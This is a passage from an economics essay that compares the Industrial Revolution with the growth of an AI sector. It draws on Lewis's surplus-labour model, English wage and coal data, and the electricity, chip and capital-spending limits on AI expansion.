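In Bar and Leukhina's version, industry is also no longer guaranteed to take over. Farms and factories can coexist indefinitely at constant shares if farm productivity grows fast enough to make up for more crowded land and keep pace with factory wages. Bar and Leukhina assume that England was in this position around 1600. They estimate that productivity was then growing by 0.16 per cent a year in rural production and 0.035 per cent elsewhere. Later changes in productivity growth ended this balance, and in their simulation farming's share falls to nearly nothing by 2000. A new technology that people already use may therefore keep a constant share for a long time, until its growth rate changes.

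### A single good

Farms and factories make the same good, so their outputs add up and have no relative price. This is the most favourable case for industry to take over.

In Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's version, this means that once factories open, total farm output shrinks whenever factory productivity grows faster than farm productivity. With land's share at 30 per cent, each percentage point of difference between the two growth rates reduces farm output by about 2.3 per cent a year. In Britain, however, farm output kept growing because a larger population needed food as well as cloth.

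Hansen and Prescott recognise that their assumption that both technologies make the same good matters. They compare their model with an earlier one by John Laitner, in which the two technologies make different products and one comes to dominate only under particular assumptions about how people's spending changes as they become richer.

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke argue that their model can include a relative price. Factory productivity then means the value of what a worker makes, or quantity multiplied by price. The equations stay the same, but the forecaster also has to predict the price. If the price of factory goods falls by 2 per cent a year while output per worker rises by 3 per cent, factories become only about 1 per cent a year more attractive to workers.

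Falling prices for industrial goods can also help start the transition. In a model by Yang and Zhu, industry at first does little to raise income per head because most people have to farm to produce enough food. Sustained growth begins only once industrial goods are cheap enough for farmers to start buying modern inputs from industry. In Hansen and Prescott's model, by contrast, workers can leave the land before farming modernises.

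### What English wages reveal about land

Bouscasse and colleagues' work on English productivity also shows how much land mattered. Their 2025 published version revises their 2022 figures, mainly by allowing land to become less important over time.

Their method starts from the demand for labour. When land is fixed, more workers mean a lower wage, unless productivity rises too:

ln(wage) = constant + ln(productivity) − slope × ln(workers)

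They estimated the slope from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives a slope of 0.70, so a 1 per cent fall in the workforce raised wages by about 0.7 per cent. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 capped wages. Given this slope, they count any change in wages that population doesn't explain as a change in productivity.

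The main data are the real wages of unskilled building workers and estimates of the English population. The population figures for years before 1540 come from manorial records and tax-like payments by villagers. Wages and population were almost exactly the same in 1630 as in 1300, so productivity could hardly have grown in between. After 1630, wages and population rose together.

The full model adds capital and, from 1760, data on land rents. Rents rose only modestly while the population and the capital stock grew very fast, which implies that land was becoming less important. Before 1760, a 1 per cent increase in land would have raised output by about 0.54 per cent. By 1860 the figure was 0.29 per cent, largely because coal had replaced energy from firewood, animals and human muscle.

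The table shows productivity growth per decade with and without this change.

| Period | Land equally important throughout | Land becoming less important | Plausible range for the second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1600 | 0% | 0% | −1 to 1% |
| 1600–1800 | 3% | 2% | 1 to 4% |
| 1810–1860 | 16% | 5% | 3 to 8% |

Accounting for land's declining role therefore removes most of the apparent leap in productivity after 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues note that one could equally call that decline a form of productivity growth. The steam engine was an invention, but their 5 per cent figure leaves out what it achieved by freeing production from land.

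### How far the evidence supports the model

The English data support the land limit at the centre of Hansen and Prescott's model. Before 1600, population explains almost all of the large movements in wages. Much of the later growth came from production that needed less land, which is the change their two technologies represent. Their assumption that farm productivity grew by about 0.9 per cent a decade is just inside the plausible range for the period before 1600.

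The data fit the timing less well. Productivity began to grow around 1600, well before factories open in Hansen and colleagues' simulation in 1745, and it grew slowly for two centuries before speeding up. Land also lost importance more slowly than in the simulation, whose figures imply that landowners received less than 4 per cent of national income by 1870. Land's share could have been a third lower than the 29 per cent that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for 1860 if land and labour were poor substitutes, but it would still have been about 19 per cent.

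Population also responded much less to income than Hansen and Prescott assumed. In their model, doubling living standards from the Malthusian level raises population growth from about 3 to 22 per cent a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues find that doubling income added only 3 to 6 percentage points to that rate. They estimate that wages and population took 115 or 356 years to recover halfway from a shock, depending on whether the number of days worked each year is allowed to vary.

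This weakens the claim that the threshold stays fixed. Hansen and colleagues' simulated economy had three centuries to adjust to better farming before 1745. After that time, about a sixth of a disturbance would remain at the faster of these two speeds, and more than half at the slower. Steady progress in farming could also keep wages high for centuries. Using the faster estimate, Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade would eventually double wages in a pre-industrial economy. The date of a switch could then depend on plagues and farm improvements several centuries earlier.

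English wages show that the land limit persisted after factories opened. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 although productivity was rising. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this to rapid population growth in an economy that still depended heavily on land, whereas Friedrich Engels blamed a similar stagnation on capitalists taking the gains. By contrast, wages in Hansen and Prescott's simulation start to rise as soon as industry does.

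## Working out where the new sector gets its labour

In Lewis's model, a new sector can expand for a long time without raising wages, which could explain why English wages stagnated while industry grew. Ghosh (2007), in *The metamorphosis of Lewis's dual economy model*, reports that Lewis took the idea partly from a 1913 history of English villages, which described how British industrialists benefited from the cheap labour of people leaving the land.

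### A flat wage and reinvested profits

Lewis's new sector consists of businesses that use capital to employ people for profit. Everyone who works outside these businesses, including peasants, street traders, porters and many servants, belongs to the old economy. Earnings there set a floor under wages in the new sector. Lewis observed that firms usually had to pay at least 30 per cent more than this floor, partly because towns were expensive and partly because people disliked regimented work. At that wage, more people wanted jobs than firms could hire.

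Some of these people came from farms, and others were women who had not had paid jobs before. In 1939, 52 women had paid jobs for every 100 men in Lancashire, but only 15 in South Wales. Lewis attributed the difference to the jobs available. Population growth added more workers. Skilled workers could be scarce, but he considered this a temporary problem because firms or governments would train more of them.

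Firms in the new sector reinvest their profits in equipment, which lets them hire more people at the same wage, and those workers generate more profit to reinvest. If an invention raises output per worker, the firms keep the gain and can expand faster. This cycle continues until surplus labour runs out, which is called the Lewis turning point. Firms then have to compete for workers the old economy needs, so wages rise and less profit is left to reinvest.

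### A numerical example

Suppose a country has 100 workers, of whom 10 are in the new sector. Each of these produces 2 units of output a year, earns a wage of 1 and needs equipment costing 5. Firms replace worn-out equipment and then reinvest half of the remaining profit, so

growth of the new sector = 0.5 × (2 − wage) / 5

At a wage of 1, the new sector grows by 10 per cent a year. If 40 of the 90 farmers are surplus labour, the new sector can expand from 10 to 50 workers in about 17 years. After that, a wage of 1.5 would cut growth to 5 per cent, and a wage of 2 would leave no profit. In practice, firms would also respond to higher wages by giving each worker more equipment, which the example leaves out.

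The flat wage is hard to maintain because farmers' incomes can rise as others leave. Suppose 90 farmers share a harvest of 67.5 units, or 0.75 each. If 40 leave and the harvest stays the same, the remaining 50 get 1.35 each, and none of them will take a factory job that pays 1. The table compares a constant farm income with one that rises as fewer farmers share the harvest. In both cases, firms have to pay a third more than farmers earn.

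| Farmers who have left | Wage with constant farm income | New sector's growth | Wage with a shared harvest | New sector's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 1 | 10% | 1.29 | 7.1% |
| 40 | 1 | 10% | 1.8 | 2% |

If farm workers share the harvest, growth has almost stopped by the time surplus labour runs out. Lewis recognised this possibility. *The Micro-foundations of Dual Economy Models* (Wang and Piesse, 2010) concludes that farm incomes rise whenever surplus workers leave, unless population growth replaces them.

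Landlords and governments can also hold farm incomes down. Lewis gives the example of Japan, where farm productivity doubled between 1880 and 1910 but higher rents and taxes took much of the gain, which kept factory wages low. He also argues that colonial employers in Africa had an interest in keeping peasants poor, and that colonial governments drove peasants into paid work by taking their land or taxing them.

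### When departing workers reduce the food supply

Lewis warned that rising food prices could stop the new sector's expansion early. In *A Theory of Economic Development* (1961), Ranis and Fei added this risk to the model by dividing the movement of workers into three phases.

In a simple example, 100 farmers harvest 100 sacks of grain and eat one each. In the first phase, ten leave for factory work and the harvest doesn't change. The remaining 90 eat 90 sacks, which leaves one for each new factory worker.

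The second phase begins when departures start to reduce the harvest, a moment Ranis and Fei call the shortage point. Suppose the next ten farmers to leave had each added half a sack to the harvest. The harvest falls to 95 sacks, and the 80 people still farming eat 80, leaving 15 for 20 factory workers. Food becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, so firms have to pay a larger part of their output in wages, even if workers live no better than before.

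In the third phase, the farmers who leave had been producing more than they ate. If the next ten to leave had each added 1.2 sacks to the harvest, only 13 sacks would be left for 30 factory workers, even if the remaining farmers still ate one sack each. Landowners gain by offering higher pay to keep workers, so farm wages rise too. Ranis and Fei call the start of this phase the commercialisation point.

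Ranis and Fei place the Lewis turning point at the shortage point, although surplus labour in their broader sense lasts until the commercialisation point. Better farming postpones the shortage, and so does population growth, because it adds surplus workers. A country can also avoid the shortage by importing food, provided it can pay for the imports.

Dale Jorgenson's rival model has no first phase. As Ghosh explains, every worker who leaves reduces farm output, and industrial wages rise steadily from the beginning.

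### Whether farm workers were ever surplus

The economists T. W. Schultz and Amartya Sen argued over whether a country could lose part of its farm workforce without losing output. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing an hour of work with a worker. If four siblings share work that three could do, each hour may be productive, but the family loses little when one leaves if the others work longer. In 1968, Lewis denied that an hour of farm work produced nothing, but he still thought that new employers in India or Egypt could take about a tenth of the unskilled workers outside the capitalist sector without significantly reducing output there.

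*The Lewis Model* (Gollin, 2014), a review of sixty years of research, finds that surveys almost always show low but positive returns to work. These returns can exaggerate what a worker adds to the economy. For example, a new street seller may earn money only by taking customers from other sellers. The review also cites an estimate by Foster and Rosenzweig that about 20 per cent of Indian farm workers could leave without reducing total output, but only if farms were first merged to an efficient size.

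Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani ran the most direct test in *Labor Rationing* (2021), arranging month-long outside jobs for 24 per cent of the workforce in local labour markets in India. During lean months, neither wages nor total employment changed, because the workers who stayed behind found more work. During busy months, wages rose immediately and local employment fell. Surplus labour therefore exists, but it is seasonal. The lean-month results overstate how many people a year-round factory could hire without raising wages, because it would also employ them during busy months.

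In *Labor Surplus Revisited*, Ranis (2012) argues that critics of the labour-surplus model focus too much on whether workers add nothing to output. He says the model only requires that workers initially add less than they receive, and that farm wages then lag well behind productivity. He presents data from several countries showing this lag. This defence makes the model more plausible but harder to test, because wages can also lag when landlords or employers have more bargaining power.

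Profits provide another test. If wages stay flat while the new sector grows, profits should take a rising share of national income until the turning point. Gollin reports Alwyn Young's finding that the shares of income going to labour and capital were roughly constant in China from 1978 to 1997 and in four other East Asian economies from 1960 to 1990. Gollin concludes that most of Lewis's detailed assumptions conflict with the evidence, but that he was right about the large differences in productivity within poor countries.

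### When China passed the turning point

Economists disagree by a decade or more about when China passed the turning point. In 2010, Zhang, Yang and Wang argued that it already had, because wages in poor rural areas of Gansu province were rising even in slack seasons. Ranis wrote in 2012 that China might have passed it. In 2013, Das and N'Diaye of the International Monetary Fund predicted that China would pass it between 2020 and 2025.

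Part of the difference may come from the definition of the turning point. Wages can begin to rise at the shortage point, while many people still do work that adds less to output than they earn. Ranis also expects wages to rise gently before the turning point as farming becomes more productive. A rising wage is therefore weak evidence that surplus labour has run out. The constant profit share also suggests that China may never have followed Lewis's model closely enough to have a clear turning point.

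Forecasters should therefore not expect to get a precise date from wages. They can more easily measure how fast workers leave the old economy.

### A new sector that makes its own workers

Lewis's new sector could build machines, but it had to recruit people. In *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation*, Schlogl and Sumner (2020) consider what happens when the new sector can also build substitutes for workers. They divide the economy into an automation-prone sector of jobs that machines can do easily, such as simple routine tasks like lifting, and an automation-resistant sector of jobs that they can't, such as creative work involving personal contact. One industry can contain both kinds of job, so the few remaining jobs in modern farming may be as hard to automate as jobs in finance.

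Adding robots to the automation-prone sector has the same effect as adding workers. It holds down wages and gradually pushes people into automation-resistant work, whereas Lewis's firms attracted people by offering better pay. If the resistant sector can't employ everyone displaced, some people become unemployed. In either case, owners of capital receive a larger share of income.

The earlier example shows why Schlogl and Sumner see no turning point. Suppose a machine worker costs 5 to build, needs another 5 of equipment and costs 0.5 a year to run. It produces 2 a year, so its yearly profit is 1.5, or 15 per cent of the investment. At a wage of 1, a human worker returns 20 per cent, so firms prefer people. Once the wage passes 1.25, machines are more profitable, so firms stop bidding wages up and the new sector can keep growing by 7.5 per cent a year after surplus labour has run out.

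If the costs of building and running the machine worker then halve, its return rises to about 23 per cent. No firm would pay a person more than 0.83 for the same work, which is too little to attract anyone from the old economy. In Lewis's model, investment eventually creates more jobs than there are people to fill them, but investment in artificial labour also creates the workers.

Schlogl and Sumner call this supply of labour unlimited because it doesn't depend on population growth, but machines still need scarce parts. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used with AI chips, is becoming a binding constraint. Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70 per cent of DRAM, the broader class of memory chips that includes it. While such parts are scarce, artificial labour stays expensive, which gives human wages some protection. The shortage resembles that of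 skilled workers in Lewis's model, which lasts only until more workers are trained.

### When scarce human work raises wages

Machines can also raise wages by making human work scarcer relative to everything else. If people still have to do some of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti call weak links, cheap machine output makes that work more valuable.

Suppose half of all workers make things that machines learn to make, while the other half do work that only people can do. The two groups' outputs initially have equal value. Machines then take over all of the first group's work, and every displaced worker joins the second group, doubling its workforce and output. The table shows what happens to real wages in human work, calculated with the constant-elasticity equation.

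| Change in machine-made output | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | down 73% | down 50% | down 13% |
| Up tenfold | up 2.6-fold | up 2.8-fold | up 1.6-fold |

At any of these elasticities, wages rise if machine-made output grows by a larger factor than the number of people in human work. Here, machine-made output has to more than double. Automation that replaces many people but adds little output will therefore lower wages. Weak links make the early losses worse, because extra human services lose value quickly while the goods that go with them remain scarce. They can also make later gains larger, once machine-made output is abundant.

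Both cases depend on some work still needing people and on displaced workers being able to do it. Schlogl and Sumner expect technology to keep changing which work can be automated, so work that is resistant today may become automation-prone later. If machines eventually do all the resistant work too, their cost limits every wage. But wages can rise if some essential work always needs people, even though the automation-prone sector has no turning point.

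The American evidence so far fits either view. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels (2026) find that industries using more AI tend to charge lower prices, partly because their labour and materials costs are lower. This could mean that AI is replacing workers, but those workers may have found jobs elsewhere. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the economics of AI, labour's share of total income has not fallen much in the 2020s.

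### The people behind AI

An AI data centre employs few people, but it depends on chip plants, equipment makers, builders, power stations and mines that employ many more. The labour intensity of the AI supply chain is the share of spending on AI that ends up as pay for human work at any of these stages. For each product,

labour intensity = wages as a share of price + the sum of (each input's share of price × that input's labour intensity)

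Counting only the workers in data centres and AI laboratories understates how much labour the AI island uses. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of direct labour costs in 2025 is only about 4 per cent of the island's value added (which includes wages), but it leaves out the wages of the people who made the chips and buildings.

The breakdown of infrastructure spending shows which suppliers matter most to the estimate of labour intensity. ARPU's *Where is the AI Money Actually Going?* cites an analysis by the investment firm Bridgewater that puts chips at about 56 per cent of spending, power and cooling at 18, construction at 15, and networking and server racks at 12. These figures are rough, but they can illustrate the calculation. Suppose labour intensity is 25 per cent for chips, 60 per cent for construction and 40 per cent for the rest. Labour intensity for the spending as a whole is then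 about 35 per cent. If it were 20 points higher for chips, the overall figure would be about 46 per cent. The same increase for construction would raise the overall figure by only three points.

Even an accurate labour share depends on prices as well as on how much work production takes. A chip company that earns very high profits has a low labour share, although it may need just as many engineers per chip as before. If competition later lowers its prices, labour's share rises even if the chips are made in the same way. A forecaster therefore also needs to know how many hours of human work go into each unit of AI capacity.

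Those hours limit how fast the sector can grow. Suppose the whole supply chain employs 0.5 per cent of workers, its output doubles every year, and the labour needed per unit falls by 20 per cent a year. Its workforce must then grow by 60 per cent a year, and would include half of all workers in just under ten years. If the labour needed per unit instead halves each year, output can double each year without more workers.

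People who lose other jobs to AI could supply some of this labour, much as surplus farm workers supplied Lewis's factories. But an office worker can't immediately replace an electrician. *Where AI is growing labor demand*, based on LinkUp's job-listing data, describes a shortage of people trained to wire data centres. It also shows openings at the chipmaker TSMC's Arizona site rising from near zero in early 2025 to more than 250 by mid-2026. Openings show where a firm is hiring, but they don't measure how much labour each chip requires.

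*Explosive growth from substitution* calls labour intensity the most uncertain part of the comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution. AI could free growth from labour, as coal helped free it from land, only if the AI sector became most of the economy and its suppliers also needed little human work. The essay argues that researchers can measure how much labour is needed now without predicting what AI will be able to do, and can study each stage of the supply chain separately. It found no serious attempt to do so.

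There still appears to be no published estimate for the whole chain. Highfill and Samuels study labour costs in industries that use AI, but not how much labour AI's suppliers need. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues point to the more basic difficulty that national accounts have no separate category for AI and include it in software, computing equipment and data assets.

Researchers could measure how much labour AI needs now by combining wage and employment data with input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses these tables to calculate how fast an economy could grow without any human labour. Researchers measuring AI's current needs would have to include foreign suppliers, such as Taiwanese chip plants and Korean memory makers. They would also have to repeat the calculation over several years, because the sector's growth depends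 on how quickly its need for labour is falling.

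## Checking what else the new sector must take from the old economy

A growing sector needs more than labour. British cotton mills needed raw cotton, fuel and food for their workers. A data centre needs electricity, chips and money to pay for both. If the old economy is slow to expand the supply of one of these inputs, the new sector may have to slow down, as it does in Ranis and Fei's model when food runs short.

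### A formula for purchased inputs

Suppose the new sector uses inputs that it buys from the old economy and equipment that it makes by reinvesting its own output. The simplest way to combine them is the Cobb–Douglas form, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1:

output = productivity × (purchased inputs)^a × (own equipment)^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of the sector's costs that goes on purchased inputs, not the CES power. In continuous rates, the equation becomes

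growth of output = productivity growth + a × growth of purchased inputs + (1 − a) × growth of own equipment

If the sector reinvests a constant fraction of its output, its equipment and its output must eventually grow at the same rate. If it also buys a constant fraction of what the old economy makes, its purchases grow at the old economy's rate. Solving for growth then gives

long-run growth = old-economy growth + productivity growth / a

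The table shows the result when the old economy grows at 3 per cent a year.

| New sector's productivity growth | Long-run growth, a = 0.5 | Long-run growth, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 2% | 7% | 23% |
| 5% | 13% | 53% |

Without productivity growth, the new sector eventually grows no faster than the old economy, even if it buys only a tenth of its inputs there. But the slowdown can take a long time. Suppose the sector's equipment initially grows by 70 per cent a year and never wears out, and productivity stays constant. The equipment's growth rate falls to 35 per cent after about three years if a is 0.5, but only after 15 years if a is 0.1.

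The sector can postpone the slowdown by taking a rising share of the old economy's supply. If it uses 1 per cent of an input and doubles its purchases every year, it will be buying the equivalent of today's entire supply after 6.6 years.

Experience can also raise productivity as the sector grows. *Capital Substitution in an Industrial Revolution* (Staley and Berg, 2012) gives an example in which labour is the fixed input. Productivity rises by 0.1 per cent a year, plus 0.55 per cent from experience for every 1 per cent of output growth. Incomes then grow by 0.29 per cent a year if equipment accounts for a tenth of costs, and by 2 per cent if it accounts for 40 per cent. If the learning effect were as large as the share of inputs the sector buys from the old economy, growth would keep accelerating. A sector that buys only a tenth of its inputs would need just 0.1 per cent of extra productivity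 for every 1 per cent of output growth to reach that point.

### Inputs needed in fixed proportion

The Cobb–Douglas form assumes that extra equipment can always make up for a missing purchase. Extra chips can't make up for missing electricity. If each unit of output needs a fixed amount of an input, then

long-run growth = growth of the input's supply + yearly rate at which the need per unit falls

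If each unit of output needs a fixed amount of an input, the supply of that input can limit growth however small its share of costs. On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, electricity made up about 4.3 per cent of the value of the AI island's output in 2025. If productivity grew by 5 per cent a year and electricity supply by 3 per cent, the Cobb–Douglas formula would allow the island to grow by nearly 120 per cent a year. If every unit of output instead needed a fixed amount of electricity, the island could grow by only 3 per cent a year. An input's cost share may be small because the input is still plentiful. Once it becomes scarce, its price can rise until it makes up a large part of the cost.

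Staley and Berg's full model covers the cases in between. Builders of capital goods combine farm products, such as horses and firewood, with industrial products, such as iron. Once the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of product passes 1, slow-growing farm output no longer holds back the economy, and growth in real earnings rises from about 0.3 to 1.9 per cent a year within roughly 150 years. Staley and Berg assume the elasticity keeps rising because firms always profit from finding substitutes, so the model doesn't explain why Britain reached the threshold when it did.

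### How Britain escaped the limits of its land

Before industry, land was the input that limited every economy. Warde (2024), in *The organic economy*, explains that people depended on plants for food, fuel, cloth and most building materials. Firewood supplied about half of the energy Europeans used, and food and fodder supplied most of the rest. Plants turn only about 0.1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them into plant matter, so a country's energy supply depended on its land area.

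Wrigley (2010) argues in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that coal removed this limit. A mine takes up very little land and gives access to energy that plants stored over millions of years.

| | 1560s | 1700–09 | 1750–59 | 1800–09 | 1850–59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coal output, million tons | 0.2 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 15.0 | 74.1 |
| Coal's share of energy, England and Wales | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |
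| Energy per head, England and Wales, gigajoules | 20.5 | 29.6 | 35.1 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

Coal use grew by about 1.7 per cent a year between 1560 and 1800, according to Soft Machines' *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*. *The rise of coal* (Warde, 2025) reports that firewood supply grew by only about 0.1 per cent a year. In the 1560s, coal supplied about a third as much energy as firewood, so at those rates it would have caught up about 70 years later, in the 1630s. Wrigley's figures put the crossover between the 1600s and the 1650s, while Warde puts it in the 1660s and 1670s.

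Coal was easier to use for heat than for motion. Brewers, salt makers and brick makers switched to coal during the seventeenth century, but movement still came mostly from muscle. Coal mining created demand for a better source of power, because horses and windmills could not pump water fast enough out of mines deeper than about 90 to 150 feet. Early steam engines burned about 20 times as much coal as later ones for the same work, so they were profitable only at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. There, they let miners reach deeper coal. In terms of the formula, industry had replaced an input that it bought from the land-based economy with one that it could expand itself.

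Miners' productivity improved much less. A miner dug about 200 tons a year in the seventeenth century and perhaps 300 in 1851, so most of the growth in output came from employing more miners.

### How much land coal and trade saved

Wrigley estimates that replacing England's coal with firewood would have taken 2 to 3 million acres of woodland in 1700 and 11 million in 1800, more than a third of the country. Historians call such land "ghost acres". The historian Kenneth Pomeranz also estimated that imported cotton, sugar and timber saved Britain 25 to 30 million acres in the early nineteenth century, perhaps half of its usable land. He argued that this saving may have outweighed the contribution of coal.

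*Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization* (Theodoridis, Warde and Kander, 2018) repeated the comparison with more goods and consistent dates. Pomeranz had compared coal use in 1815 with cotton imports in 1830, by which time coal use had nearly doubled. He had also counted cotton as the land needed to produce the same amount of wool, which takes about 20 times as much land per ton as cotton. Theodoridis and colleagues counted the land that growers actually used. They also assumed that an acre of woodland yields 0.85 to 1.2 tons of dry wood a year, while Pomeranz assumed 1.45 tons and Wrigley 2.

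On these assumptions, British coal output around 1832 was equivalent to 90 to 127 million acres, about twice the land area of Great Britain. Even with Pomeranz's wood yield, it was equivalent to about 44 million acres, more than his total for imports. The import that used the most land was potash, an alkali that settlers in North America made from wood ash as they cleared forests. British firms used it for soap, bleach and glass. Because of potash, Britain was a net importer of land in 1832. By 1849 it had become a net exporter, because making its iron and textiles used so much energy from coal.

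Imported food became important later. Wrigley notes that England's population doubled between 1600 and 1800 while the country remained largely self-sufficient in food. By 1849, Britain's net imports of grain took more foreign land to grow than its net imports of cotton. *The growing dependence of Britain on trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) finds a similar change in a model of world trade, in which trade had only a small effect on British living standards in the 1760s but a very large one by the 1850s. In a related paper, Clark and colleagues conclude that Britain depended mainly on trade with the rest of the world, where it sold its textiles, rather than with the American colonies.

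### Objections to the coal thesis

Warde finds that Britain turned to coal because it was cheaper to dig and carry, not because the country ran out of trees; the supply of firewood rose until the middle of the eighteenth century. Firewood still became more expensive. Wrigley cites evidence that one London buyer paid over 80 per cent more for it in the 1610s than in the 1580s, while the price of coal hardly changed.

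Clark and Jacks pose a more serious challenge in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2007. They calculate that if Britain had imported all its coal by sea, the extra transport would have cost 3.9 per cent of English GDP. If Europe had had no usable coal at all, households could have burned wood from the Baltic instead. This would have doubled their fuel costs, a loss of at most about 2 per cent of GDP in the 1860s. Industry would have lost at least another 4 per cent if it had used as much energy as before. The household and industrial losses together equal about three years of growth at 2 per cent a year.

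Clark and Jacks acknowledge that such calculations become less reliable the further they depart from actual conditions. By their figures, replacing the coal England used in the 1860s with wood would have taken about 72 million acres of managed woodland at English yields, and coal output had grown nearly fivefold in the previous half-century. Wood supply would have had to grow about as fast from a limited area of forest, which would probably have raised prices well above those in the calculation.

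Clark and Jacks also find that mine owners charged rents averaging only about a tenth of the pithead price for access to their coal, so owners evidently didn't expect cheap coal to run out. They infer that coal output grew because demand rose and transport and taxes became cheaper, and that it could have grown earlier. This weakens the claim that coal started the Industrial Revolution, but fits the claim that it kept growth going. An input stops limiting growth when suppliers can produce much more of it at nearly the same cost.

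Other evidence on coal's importance is mixed. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2021) compares cities at different distances from coalfields and estimates that coal explains about 60 per cent of the growth in European city populations from 1750 to 1900. Some of the new residents may have moved from places without coal, so the figure probably overstates coal's effect on Europe as a whole. Tepper and Borowiecki modelled how fast Britain's population could grow without living standards falling. They find that coal, capital and trade played a minor role compared with better technology and the move out of farming.

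### Electricity for AI

AI's demand for power has grown much faster than electricity systems normally do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the data centres OpenAI uses had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Its computing power grew about fourfold a year and its electrical capacity about threefold, so the electricity needed per unit of computing fell by about a quarter a year.

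The 10.7 million H100s that Korinek and McKelvey estimate for the United States in 2025 would need about 12 gigawatts at OpenAI's ratio of power to computing. The country uses a little under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so AI could still expand by taking a larger share. If computing continued to triple each year and efficiency kept improving at its recent pace, in four to five years AI would need as much electricity as the country uses now.

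Utilities can't add supply that quickly. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier. Data-centre owners can avoid part of the wait by installing gas turbines on site, but turbine makers also need time to expand. Even if the power available to AI grew by only 10 per cent a year, computing could grow by about 47 per cent a year if efficiency kept improving at its recent rate. Better algorithms would let AI output grow faster than computing.

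### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times as large as in 2024. Installing finished chips takes little time. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of the year. But building a new chip plant takes years. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024.

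Demand for AI chips has recently outrun supply, and the price of renting one for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. The leading AI companies can keep growing for a while by taking chips from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20 per cent and their computing power quadrupled each year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth after that would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year.

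### Money

Capital spending has grown fast enough to pay for much of this expansion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent in a year. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole of 2026. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so its immediate limit was supply rather than money.

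Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a broader forecast from the research firm TrendForce, which expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 per cent, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up about 60 per cent. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that higher equipment prices account for some of the increase, so physical capacity will grow more slowly than spending.

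These figures imply that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025, nearly twice the AI island's value added of $251 billion. The comparison is rough because the companies' budgets include Chinese data centres, warehouses and ordinary computing. Even so, revenue from advertising, online shopping and conventional cloud services pays for much of the AI sector's equipment, so the sector does not yet grow by reinvesting its own output.

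Such funding has a limit. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at almost 1 per cent of world output in 2026. All investment, including housing and roads, makes up about a quarter of world output. If AI spending grew by 60 per cent a year and world output by 5 per cent in money terms, AI would absorb that entire quarter in less than eight years. AI spending could keep growing at that pace for longer only if AI itself raised world output or people consumed less.

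### What the competition costs the old economy

When a new sector bids for an input whose supply grows slowly, everyone else who uses it pays more. In a column for VoxEU, Wrigley recalls Thomas More's complaint that sheep were "eating up men", because land that produced wool could not also produce food. Coal, by contrast, freed land for farming, and farmers also used coal to burn lime, which improved their soil. A new sector can therefore help the old economy if it supplies its own inputs rather than competing for existing supplies.

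Electricity prices already show some of this pressure. In PJM, the electricity market that serves 13 American states from New Jersey to Illinois, power stations receive payments for being available when demand peaks. These payments rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. The market's independent monitor mainly blames the growth of data centres, although plant closures and new market rules also contributed. Households and factories pay most of the resulting bill. Buyers of ordinary computers also pay more, because chipmakers can earn more by supplying AI firms.

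The effect on land will probably stay local for now. Like a coal mine, a data centre produces a lot on a small site, so it can raise land prices near power lines with little effect on farmland prices elsewhere. Large solar farms built to power it would need far more space.

Interest rates are harder to judge because inflation, government deficits and central banks also move them, so a rise would be weak evidence that AI was crowding out the rest of the economy. If AI firms borrow heavily, they compete for savings with home buyers, governments and other businesses. So far the largest firms have paid for much of their expansion out of profits, which limits that competition. But Epoch AI finds that capital spending now takes up most of those firms' operating profits, and TrendForce expects spending to rise by more than $500 billion in 2027. Unless profits rise by a similar amount, the firms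 will have to raise more money from lenders and shareholders.

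## Judging speed from the movement of workers out of farming

Shortages of labour, fuel and money all held back earlier takeovers, and the speed at which workers left farming reflects their combined effect. Economists call the long shift of workers and output from farming to industry and services "structural transformation". The share of workers in farming fell from 60 to 20 per cent over about two centuries in Britain and about 24 years in South Korea.

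### Five countries compared

The table gives the approximate years in which farming's share of employment fell past each level.

| Country | 60% | 40% | 20% | Years from 60% to 40% | Years from 40% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, all workers | 1650s | 1690s | 1863 | 40 | 170 |
| Britain, men only | 1625 | 1820 | 1870 | 195 | 50 |
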